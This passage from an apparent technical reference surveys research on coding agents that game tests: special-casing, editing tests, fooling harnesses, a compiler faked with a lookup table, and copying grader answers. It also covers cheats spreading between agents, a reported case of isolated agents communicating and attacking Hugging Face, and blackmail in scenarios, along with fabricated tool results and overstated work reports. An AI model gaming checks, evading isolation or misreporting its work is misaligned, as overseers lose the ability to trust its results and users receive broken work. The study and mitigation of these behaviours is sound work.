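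A test meets a low bar if it fails before the reference fix and passes after it, since this involves only two versions of the code. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) tries each test on many patches, using 82,579 patches across 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best setup met the before-and-after standard on 59% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9% of the tasks.

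Poor tests do not always hurt. *REAgent* (2026) reports substantial gains from generated tests, even though only 23% to 46% of them were correct. The harm probably depends on how much weight the harness gives to the test. ExecCritic gives it considerable weight, because the work ends when the test passes.

### Whether agents' own tests change the outcome

Most coding agents have no separate tester and decide for themselves whether to write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in a minimal harness. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the tasks and wrote new test files on 84%. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote test files on only 2.4%.

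Models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions and compared each model with itself. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on 478 of the 500 tasks, but it solved 359 with or without the request. The request was followed by 27 new successes and 27 new failures, which may be ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer tasks when asked to write tests. The researchers told two other models not to write tests. Kimi K2 Thinking then solved 13 fewer tasks and read 49% fewer tokens, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer and read 33% fewer tokens.

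None of these differences is statistically significant, but the study can't rule out a real loss from skipping tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the results concern only the value of writing new ones.

The contents of the test files may explain part of the result. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. A check fails by itself when the value is wrong, but a printed value helps only if the agent reads it and notices the error. Much of this testing therefore just shows the agent what the program does. If the agent has misread the bug report, that will affect how it interprets the output.

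### How often passing patches are wrong

The hidden tests that score these experiments can also miss errors. Wu and colleagues summarize PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests. When the auditors ran all of the developers' tests, 68 of the patches (8%) turned out to be wrong.

Adding tests exposes more errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. In a manual review of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

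The strengthened tests are also sometimes wrong. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 60 Django patches that these tests had rejected and found that 8 were correct. Seven of the 8 had failed over a detail that the bug report did not specify, such as the name of a helper function, and the eighth had failed because of a broken test. Of 30 patches that the tests had accepted, 3 were wrong on inputs that no test tried. Accepted patches outnumber rejected ones by about four to one. If these error rates held for the whole set, wrongly accepted patches would outnumber wrongly rejected ones, and the true share of wrong patches would be above 20%, although three cases are weak evidence.

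Sometimes the tests are adequate but the program that reads their results makes errors. SWE-bench's harness extracts each test's name and result from a text log. For one Django task, it recorded the description "Tests altering of the primary key." as the name of a test. After correcting such errors, *UTBoost* (2025) found 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passing.

A patch can also work and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. After adjusting for this baseline, METR estimated that the maintainers would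 reject about half of the agents' test-passing patches.

Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the bug, but the maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejection rate overstates how many were wrong. The agents also had no chance to respond to the reviews, which a human contributor would have had. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate may be quite different for agents in late 2026.

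Benchmark tests can be too strict as well as too weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents reviewing the benchmark judged weak tests to be the main problem in 4.1% of the tasks, while human engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Tests in other tasks required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected working code. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

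### Making tests stronger

Property-based testing checks a program against a rule, using many automatically generated inputs instead of fixed examples. For the day-counting program in the previous section, one rule is that moving the end date one day later must raise the count by exactly one. A program that ignores leap days breaks this rule, but perhaps only when the end date moves from 29 February to 1 March, which happens once in 1,461 days. A thousand random dates would miss the error about half the time, so the tester should also include dates that are likely to cause errors. Even testing every date would not reveal that the user wanted to count both the first day and the last, because the program obeys the rule whether it counts both or only one.

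Some checks don't require knowing what the program is supposed to do. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that generates inputs and checks only that the program doesn't crash or misuse memory. It rejected 321 of 427 patches that reviewers had labelled as overfitted. But when its developers built it into a repair tool, the repair tool correctly fixed only one more bug. Rejecting a wrong patch helps only if the repair tool can then find a right one, which was also difficult for GenProg.

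Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports any difference, so nobody has to write down the expected outputs. In a study that compared patches with the developers' own fixes, it flagged 274 of 381 patches that earlier reviewers had labelled incorrect. It also flagged 16 of 257 that they had labelled correct. Of those 16, 10 turned out to be incorrect and 6 were false alarms.

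Results for coding agents are harder to interpret. PatchDiff's differential tests flagged 260 of 877 patches, including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests. The auditors examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, which often suggests that the bug report doesn't fully specify the correct behaviour. In such cases, a difference in behaviour points to a specific question to resolve but doesn't show which version is right.

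An agent fixing a new bug has no reference fix. It can compare its patch with the old code to help protect features that already work. In one experiment, tests generated from the old code reduced new breakage in 16 of 19 cases. They improved incomplete fixes in two cases but made them worse in two others, because a test that expects the old program's output can preserve the bug. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found, on 224 bugs, that generated tests changed the patches but did not make incorrect ones correct.

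A stricter filter usually discards more correct answers along with the wrong ones. In an experiment on the SWT-Bench benchmark, researchers kept only the patches that passed generated tests. By the benchmark's standard, 47.8% of the kept patches were correct, but the filter had discarded 80% of all the correct patches. That may be acceptable for an agent that can easily write many patches for each bug. If the agent writes only one, the filter will usually reject it even when it is correct.

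## Passing the tests without doing the task

Reward hacking means getting a high score from a checker without doing the task the score is meant to measure. For a coding agent, the score usually depends on whether the tests pass. Weak tests also miss honest mistakes, but in reward hacking the agent fits its work to the tests instead of the task.

The simplest way to game the tests is special-casing, in which the code checks for a test's inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. An agent can also change the tests, for example by deleting one that fails. Or it can interfere with the program that runs the tests or records their results, so that the program reports a failure as a pass.

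An agent that has done any of these can write "all tests pass" and point to a supporting log without having done the task.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

A pass alone doesn't show whether the agent did the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by building tasks whose tests no correct program can pass. They took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong. For example, one task is to count the integers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right count for one input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible results from the same code.

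The agents were instructed not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. An agent that passed any task had therefore broken the instructions, and its cheating rate was the share of tasks it passed.

The 2025 rates are out of date, but they show how much cheating depends on the setting. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. The Claude models mostly changed the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

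Some of these cheats are less bad than the name suggests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of them corrected a wrong test, which a user might well want, although the agents had been told not to. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro showed that faulty tests also occur in practice. An agent that meets such a test can fail, report the problem or game the test, and only gaming the test hides the problem from the user.

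*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured how often models current in November 2026 passed the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (22%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (3%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (2%). Sonnet sits between the other two in Anthropic's range, so the rate does not simply rise or fall with ability. Every cheat used a special case. No model passed a conflicting task, where a single special case cannot satisfy both demands. All of Sonnet's passes were therefore on the one-off tasks, where its rate was 43%. That is far above GPT-5's 2.9% on the same kind of task a year earlier, but Sonnet had tools and GPT-5 did not.

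The agents in the study's main experiment cheated early. The experiment produced 55 cheats, including 9 from runs in which the agents knew that an AI reviewer would read the session. The median cheat came on the model's fourth turn, and 16 of the 55 came before the agent had run any test. The agents seem to have read the test file, seen the contradiction and written a special case for it.

Each session ended as soon as a submission passed, and Ghosh then asked the agent for a final report. All 55 reports named the special case. Sonnet and Opus had disclosed none of their 52 cheats before being asked, mostly because they had written no text for the user. Asking takes almost no effort, though this request invited candour by asking for "anything they should know", and an agent writing a routine summary might leave the special case out.

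### Tasks with an honest solution

Agents game the tests much less often when a correct solution would pass. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each in a folder where the agent could read and edit the tests. They held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. They also looked for edits to the test files and had language models review the finished code. A person then judged the suspicious cases.

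On 145 problems with clear tests, Codex (with GPT-5) wrote expected answers into its code once (0.7%) and Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4) did so three times (2.1%). Google's Gemini CLI never did, though it once altered the test program even though its solution was correct. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On those, Codex hard-coded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. These agents date from 2025. In a separate set of runs that included newer models, the rate fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable.

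Difficulty alone does not seem to cause much gaming. Codex failed to find a correct general solution to 33 of the clear problems and hard-coded answers to only one of them. Claude Code failed on 84 and hard-coded answers to three. On another 30, it wrote what the researchers call a heuristic solution, such as one that solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer for large ones. That could be an honest partial attempt or a way to pass tests without solving the problem, and the finished code often doesn't show which.

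Agents may cheat more when a test is contradictory because they can solve the rest of the problem and need to add only one special case to pass. *ImpossibleBench* also found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, which would fit this explanation.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models that rarely gamed standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. The benchmark gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as analysing a log file, that could be completed honestly or by a shortcut. Rates of shortcut-taking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, o3 found the grader's answers in its workspace and copied them in two tool calls, whereas the honest route takes about eight. When the answers were removed, the same agent solved the task honestly, so it had not taken the shortcut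 for lack of ability.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, warns against pooling reward-hacking rates from different benchmarks, because they depend on the task and the harness. It also matters what each rate is a share of. On impossible tasks, the rate applies only to cases where honest work cannot pass. To estimate how much of an agent's passing work is gamed, let h be the share of tasks it solves honestly and g the share of the remaining tasks on which it games the tests successfully. If no other wrong work passes, then

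share of passing work that is gamed = (1 − h)g / (h + (1 − h)g)

Codex solved about 77% of the clear problems in *EvilGenie* and hard-coded answers to about 3% of the rest. If all those hard-coded answers had passed, under 1% of its passing solutions would have come from gaming the tests. With the same solve rate and Sonnet 5.5's 43% gaming rate from the one-off tasks, the share would be 11%. The higher figure is appropriate only if the failures come from bad tests. If the agent fails because the problems are too hard for it, the lower figure is probably closer.

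Gabor and colleagues also found that hidden tests detect gaming imperfectly. Across all 154 problems and the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were heuristics, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual input. Hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed every test. Two of its three hard-coded submissions failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to submissions that passed those tests would have overlooked these two.

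A language model that reviewed the code did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Longer code is harder to review. In *ImpossibleBench*, reviewing models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting because the altered test required it. The agent called this backward compatibility, and the reviewing model accepted the explanation.

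### Long projects

If nobody reads all the code in a large program, the tests become the main evidence that it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far that evidence can mislead. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests try one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

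Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) still had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points across three search methods. The worst gaps were on the largest projects. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small projects had large gaps and vice versa.

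The clearest exploit came from Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. It submitted a 2,900-line lookup table that recognized the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

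Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked alone but failed in combination. One database passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share the information that a combined query needs. Zhao and colleagues include these failures in the reward hacking gap but acknowledge that they aren't deliberate. The failures are closer to the overfitting that GenProg showed, so the gap is better read as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

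A second C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and without reference to *SpecBench*, supports that reading. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. The test suite that guided its development contained only valid programs, so the gap came from an untested requirement, and there was no sign of gaming.

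### Why training on tests encourages it

The search that kept the lookup table discarded better programs with lower scores. Reinforcement learning on test results applies the same kind of selection to the model itself. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a task, the tests score each one, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose that 15 of 16 attempts are honest and fail, and the other one special-cases the tests and passes. Only that attempt earns a reward, so training reinforces special-casing. If honest attempts also pass, special-casing has no such advantage. Training therefore encourages gaming most on tasks that are too hard for the model or have faulty tests.

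The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to the gap between what developers want and the simpler measure that training optimizes. Including hidden tests in the reward, as *RLEF* does, narrows this gap because the model can't special-case inputs it has never seen. Hidden tests don't help if the model can interfere with the program that reports the results.

Training can reinforce gaming only if the model tries it at least once. Part of the tendency may come from earlier training, in which the model learns by imitating examples. *Countdown-Code* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating in 1% of those examples was enough to set off severe gaming during later reinforcement learning.

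Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tracked how gaming develops in four small open-weight models. The reward came from a test harness that a program could fool. A stricter harness also scored the programs, but its scores did not affect training. When the instructions described the first harness's weaknesses, the models' scores on it rose during training while their strict scores stayed near zero, because they were learning to fool the harness instead of solving the problems. Instructions that prohibited gaming the harness delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

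Evidence from larger models is less direct. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Zero gamed 13.9% of the tasks and DeepSeek-V3 gamed 0.6%. Both were trained from the same base model, R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly by imitation. Because their training also differed in other ways, the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap.

Learning to game tests can also change how a model behaves in other situations. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced an earlier Anthropic finding of this effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to game them. By the end, the runs that had learned to game the tests did so almost every time. They then placed the models in invented scenarios unrelated to coding. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a system that would monitor it from being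 introduced. In another, it could expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Misconduct rose in the runs that had learned to game the tests, but not in the others.

When the training prompt said that gaming the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to game them, but its misconduct elsewhere stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to do so. This suggests that the wider misconduct comes more from what the model associates with gaming than from the gaming itself.

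Jose and Stastny also tried to change that association beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described gaming as compatible with good conduct. The model then spoke more favourably of gaming, even when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, its average misconduct score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The study covers one model and a short training run, and Jose and Stastny mention another replication in which the permissive prompt had no measurable benefit. Permission in the prompt is therefore a promising but not yet dependable remedy for the spread of misconduct, and it does not make the test results more trustworthy.

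### Spread between agents

Agents that work in teams can learn to game tests by reading one another's code, without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on programming problems with one faulty test and instructed the agents not to game it. Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, the agents could open a record of their teammates' code that marked each program as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted program that cheated, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

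An accepted cheat seems to encourage copying both because it signals permission and because it supplies a method that works. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. Permission also had an effect without any example to copy. Of 68 single agents that read a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Showing single agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from or whether it had been accepted, raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

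Catching a cheat therefore doesn't stop other agents from cheating if they can still read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the record. A warning from an honest agent worked better. One message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheats from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second message cut them to 2. But once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

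Cheating carried over to new problems in some settings. On a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% for agents that had encountered an accepted cheat on the first problem and 32% for those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

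Models also differ greatly in how much they cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one.

Hu and colleagues found a different ranking. They showed agents programs written by a small open-weight model that had learned in training to interfere with the test harness. After seeing ten such programs, Claude Opus 4.7 used the same trick in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. When the examples came from another model with a different trick, Opus 4.7's rate was 19%. The researchers suggest that agents copied the first trick more readily because it resembled ordinary testing code. The two studies used different models and different kinds of cheat, so neither shows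 that one company's models are generally more resistant.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts.

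### What reduces gaming, and at what cost

The table compares countermeasures that researchers have tested. The figures from *ImpossibleBench* are for 2025 models.

| Measure | Effect on gaming | Cost to honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the tests (Zhong and colleagues) | Passes on impossible SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero | Lower scores on ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only (Zhong and colleagues) | Stopped changes to the tests, but not special-casing | Little or none |
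| Strict instructions (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench ones | No significant loss on ordinary LiveCodeBench tasks |
| One added sentence in the prompt (Ghosh) | Sonnet 5.5 fell from 22 cheats on 60 tasks to between 1 and 8 | 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks passed, against 29 without it |
| A way to report an impossible task (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | A fairly small loss on ordinary tasks |
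| Closing off shortcuts in the workspace (Thaman) | Exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 88% | No loss of task success |

Hiding the tests works best but also removes useful feedback. A harness can still give some feedback by letting the agent read one set of tests and judging the finished work with another. Making the tests read-only has fewer drawbacks and suits agents that cheat mainly by editing tests, as Claude Opus 4.1 did. It would not have stopped any of the final cheats in *Truthgate*, because they all used code that special-cased the tests.

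Instructions are the easiest measure to apply. Ghosh tried four sentences, each on the same 60 one-off tasks. Sonnet cheated on 8 after a notice that an AI reviewer would read the session, on 6 after a notice that a person would review the work, and on 6 after "This session is recorded." It cheated on only 1 after "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." That instruction mentions no observer, so the prospect of detection probably isn't the whole explanation. The comparison included only 30 ordinary tasks, so it could have missed a small harm to honest work, and the sentences were tested mainly on Sonnet. Prohibitions may work less well in training, where the models that Hu and colleagues studied learned to game the harness anyway.

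An agent that can report a task as impossible has an alternative to failing repeatedly or cheating. Without this option, allowing the models in *ImpossibleBench* several submissions with feedback raised their average pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, but it also raised their average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on tasks whose tests conflict with the instructions.

Adding more visible tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. In an earlier study, the same group asked models to speed up code and to review their own progress for signs of gaming as they worked. The share of tasks with a better visible score but no real improvement fell from 78.5% to about 60% in the two best settings. Two other settings did not reduce it. On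 a second benchmark, a setting that had helped on the first raised the share from 44% to 65%.

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, code review by another agent reduced the number of programs that gamed the tests and reached the user, but the reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. A harness that automatically rejects flagged programs will therefore lose some correct work. It makes more sense to rerun a flagged program on new inputs or have a person read it.

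## False reports from agents that can run code

A coding agent usually ends a task with a work report, its own account of what it did and found, and many users read little else. In the basic agent loop, no program compares this report with the tool output. If the report describes a call that never ran, the interpreter raises no error, because it processes only the code the agent submits, not the report.

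An agent can report a result without running any tool. It can pass on wrong or unusable output from a tool. Or it can do real work and overstate what it achieved, which seems to be the most common problem in current coding agents.

### Results without a tool call

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents on simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Some agents reported results that no tool had produced. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never did this, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did it in 38.5% of runs, and Hermes-3, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate at 42.5%. These rates are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that language-model judges flagged.

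Much of the problem came from the harness. The model called a tool by writing a line beginning "Action:" and finished by writing one beginning "Final Answer:". It could write both in the same response, in which case the harness accepted the final answer and ended the episode without running the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call. In many of them, the model requested data and then wrote its own guess at the data before any was returned.

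The obvious remedy is to stop generation after the model writes a tool call, then run the call before letting the model continue. Many model providers offer native function calling, which makes each tool request a separate structured message and has a similar effect. Gurram did not measure how much either change reduces invented results, but Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling. The reported rates are therefore specific to this harness, and most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause of the invented results. In a separate trial with four OpenAI models, the rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

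A reader who sees only the final answer will often miss the problem. Gurram built a validator that checks which tools ran, with which arguments, and whether their output supports the values in the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a simple program compared its answers with reference texts, but only 5.6% on the validator. Three human annotators also judged runs, with only a description of each task to go by, which is about what a user has. The validator disagreed with the majority of them on 18 runs. The correct tool output supported the validator in 16 of those runs and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

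Current coding agents appear to be much better at running their tests before they report. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents programming tasks in small repositories. The commands the agents ran were readable for two of them, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. These two ran the test suite before the final message in all 288 steps.

### Bad results passed on

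A tool can also run without error but return a result for the wrong input. Gurram simulated this by changing one argument in the model's first tool call after the model had written it. For example, the harness might change a request for the weather in London to one for Manchester. The altered call was still valid, so the tool ran normally, and the agent could recover only by noticing the mismatch and calling the tool again.

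Across 1,085 pairs of runs on the same tasks, the change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. This average includes many runs in which no tool ran, where the change could not have had any effect. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one tool call and no call failed, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Across all pairs, 286 answers went from right to wrong, and in 157 of those runs the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

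An agent that reports Manchester's weather as London's has made a mistake rather than confabulated, but the user still gets a wrong answer. A log showing that the tool ran and returned the reported value would not reveal the error unless someone also compared the tool's arguments with the user's request.

The experiment also shows that a stable error rate can be a misleading measure of robustness. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate barely moved, from 94.9% to 95.4%, because it hardly ever ran a tool and so had no bad result to pass on. Across all the models tested, the error rate rose 22 points by the validator's measure, but only 2.5 points when three language models judged the same pairs against the reference texts.

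Sometimes the tool returns nothing usable at all. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions, such as the balance of a bank account, that only a tool could answer. The tool always failed. The researchers classed a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or refused for a false reason, such as a policy that did not exist. Overall, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on what the tool reported:

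| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error status (server error or timeout) | 0% |
| Status "ok", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Status "ok", with the value redacted | 45.3% |

The highest figures need careful interpretation because an agent counts as dishonest whether it invents a balance of $4,182.30 or repeats a garbled string as if it were the balance. The user would probably notice the string, but the invented balance could go straight into a spreadsheet.

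Missing data may be more dangerous when what remains looks complete. In Sethi and colleagues' cut-off replies, the requested value was visibly absent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that faults that returned a plausible fragment were the most harmful. Agents repeated the call in only 55 of 609 runs with partial data. Even DeepSeek, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2% of its runs with one fault of this kind. Agents that retried failed calls mostly reported honestly, but too few retried after receiving partial data to show whether retrying would help there.

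Sethi and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. They told the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and the dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling it to verify the tool's output, without naming a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. Giving an agent an acceptable alternative to answering seems to help, much as some agents cheated less on impossible tasks when they could report them as impossible. None of the nine agent frameworks the researchers audited included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

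However, every tool call in this test failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the instruction would make an agent reject good data. A safer first step may be to fix the tool so that it returns an error whenever the requested value is missing or unreadable. The results suggest that this would help, but the researchers haven't tested it.

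### Real work, overstated

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the records of those sessions. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

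To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. Some claims fit more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding. The interface still requested 100. |
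| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported that the number of pending to-do items had risen from 6 to 14. It had added four, which made ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent stated that a tool omits its closing message in trial runs. The user produced a trial run that contained the message. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check referred to the previous version. |

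Most of these agents had done real work. One merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done." Every step in the log had succeeded, but the agent had pushed to the project's main repository. The pull request the user cared about drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the changes never reached it.

Agents can also miss errors by filtering a program's output. In another session, an agent ran a linter, a program that looks for errors in source code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". That left one line, which showed that the linter had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent announced "All clean", but the linter can print this line even when it finds errors, and a later check found one.

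Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed, so wholly invented test runs, like the example at the start of this reference, seem to be a small part of the problem. They may be undercounted, though, because the set contains only claims that users noticed. A user soon notices a broken feature but may not question a false statement about a test run if the code happens to work.

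Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of 3 messages and 5.6 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. False reports caused only part of this extra work and dissatisfaction, because some of the time went into finishing work the task required anyway, and broken software annoys people however the agent describes it.

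### Why the rates differ

Other studies found far fewer false claims. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents. In two of the three groups of tasks, they compared 61 final reports with the coding agents' own records and found that the records contradicted a claim in 9 (15%). In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both examples, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion, while the other 21 admitted partial completion or failure.

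These reports were more reliable than the products they described. Agents that the builders created from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on hidden cases, but the researchers did not count a report as false merely because the product later failed those cases. In a third group of tasks, the researchers instead checked claims made by the delivered agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent, it falsely reported an outcome on at least one hidden case.

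Dhuri's rate was lower still, at 11 of 209 completion claims (5%). Dhuri counted an over-claim when the agent reported the task complete but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. All 11 came from Codex, in four repositories where a rules file required certain requests to include an identifying key, so that a repeated request would not take effect twice. Codex applied the rule more widely than the task asked, and the hidden tests never sent the key. Codex had correctly reported that its own tests passed. These cases look more like a disagreement about the requirements than false reports, and they probably would not count under Wang and colleagues' rule.

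Dhuri's measure would also miss many of the errors that Yang and colleagues found, because a program can pass most of its tests while the agent reports the wrong version or a deployment that never took place. Dhuri's tasks were also much easier. Without the rules file, the agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests, so almost any claim of completion was true.

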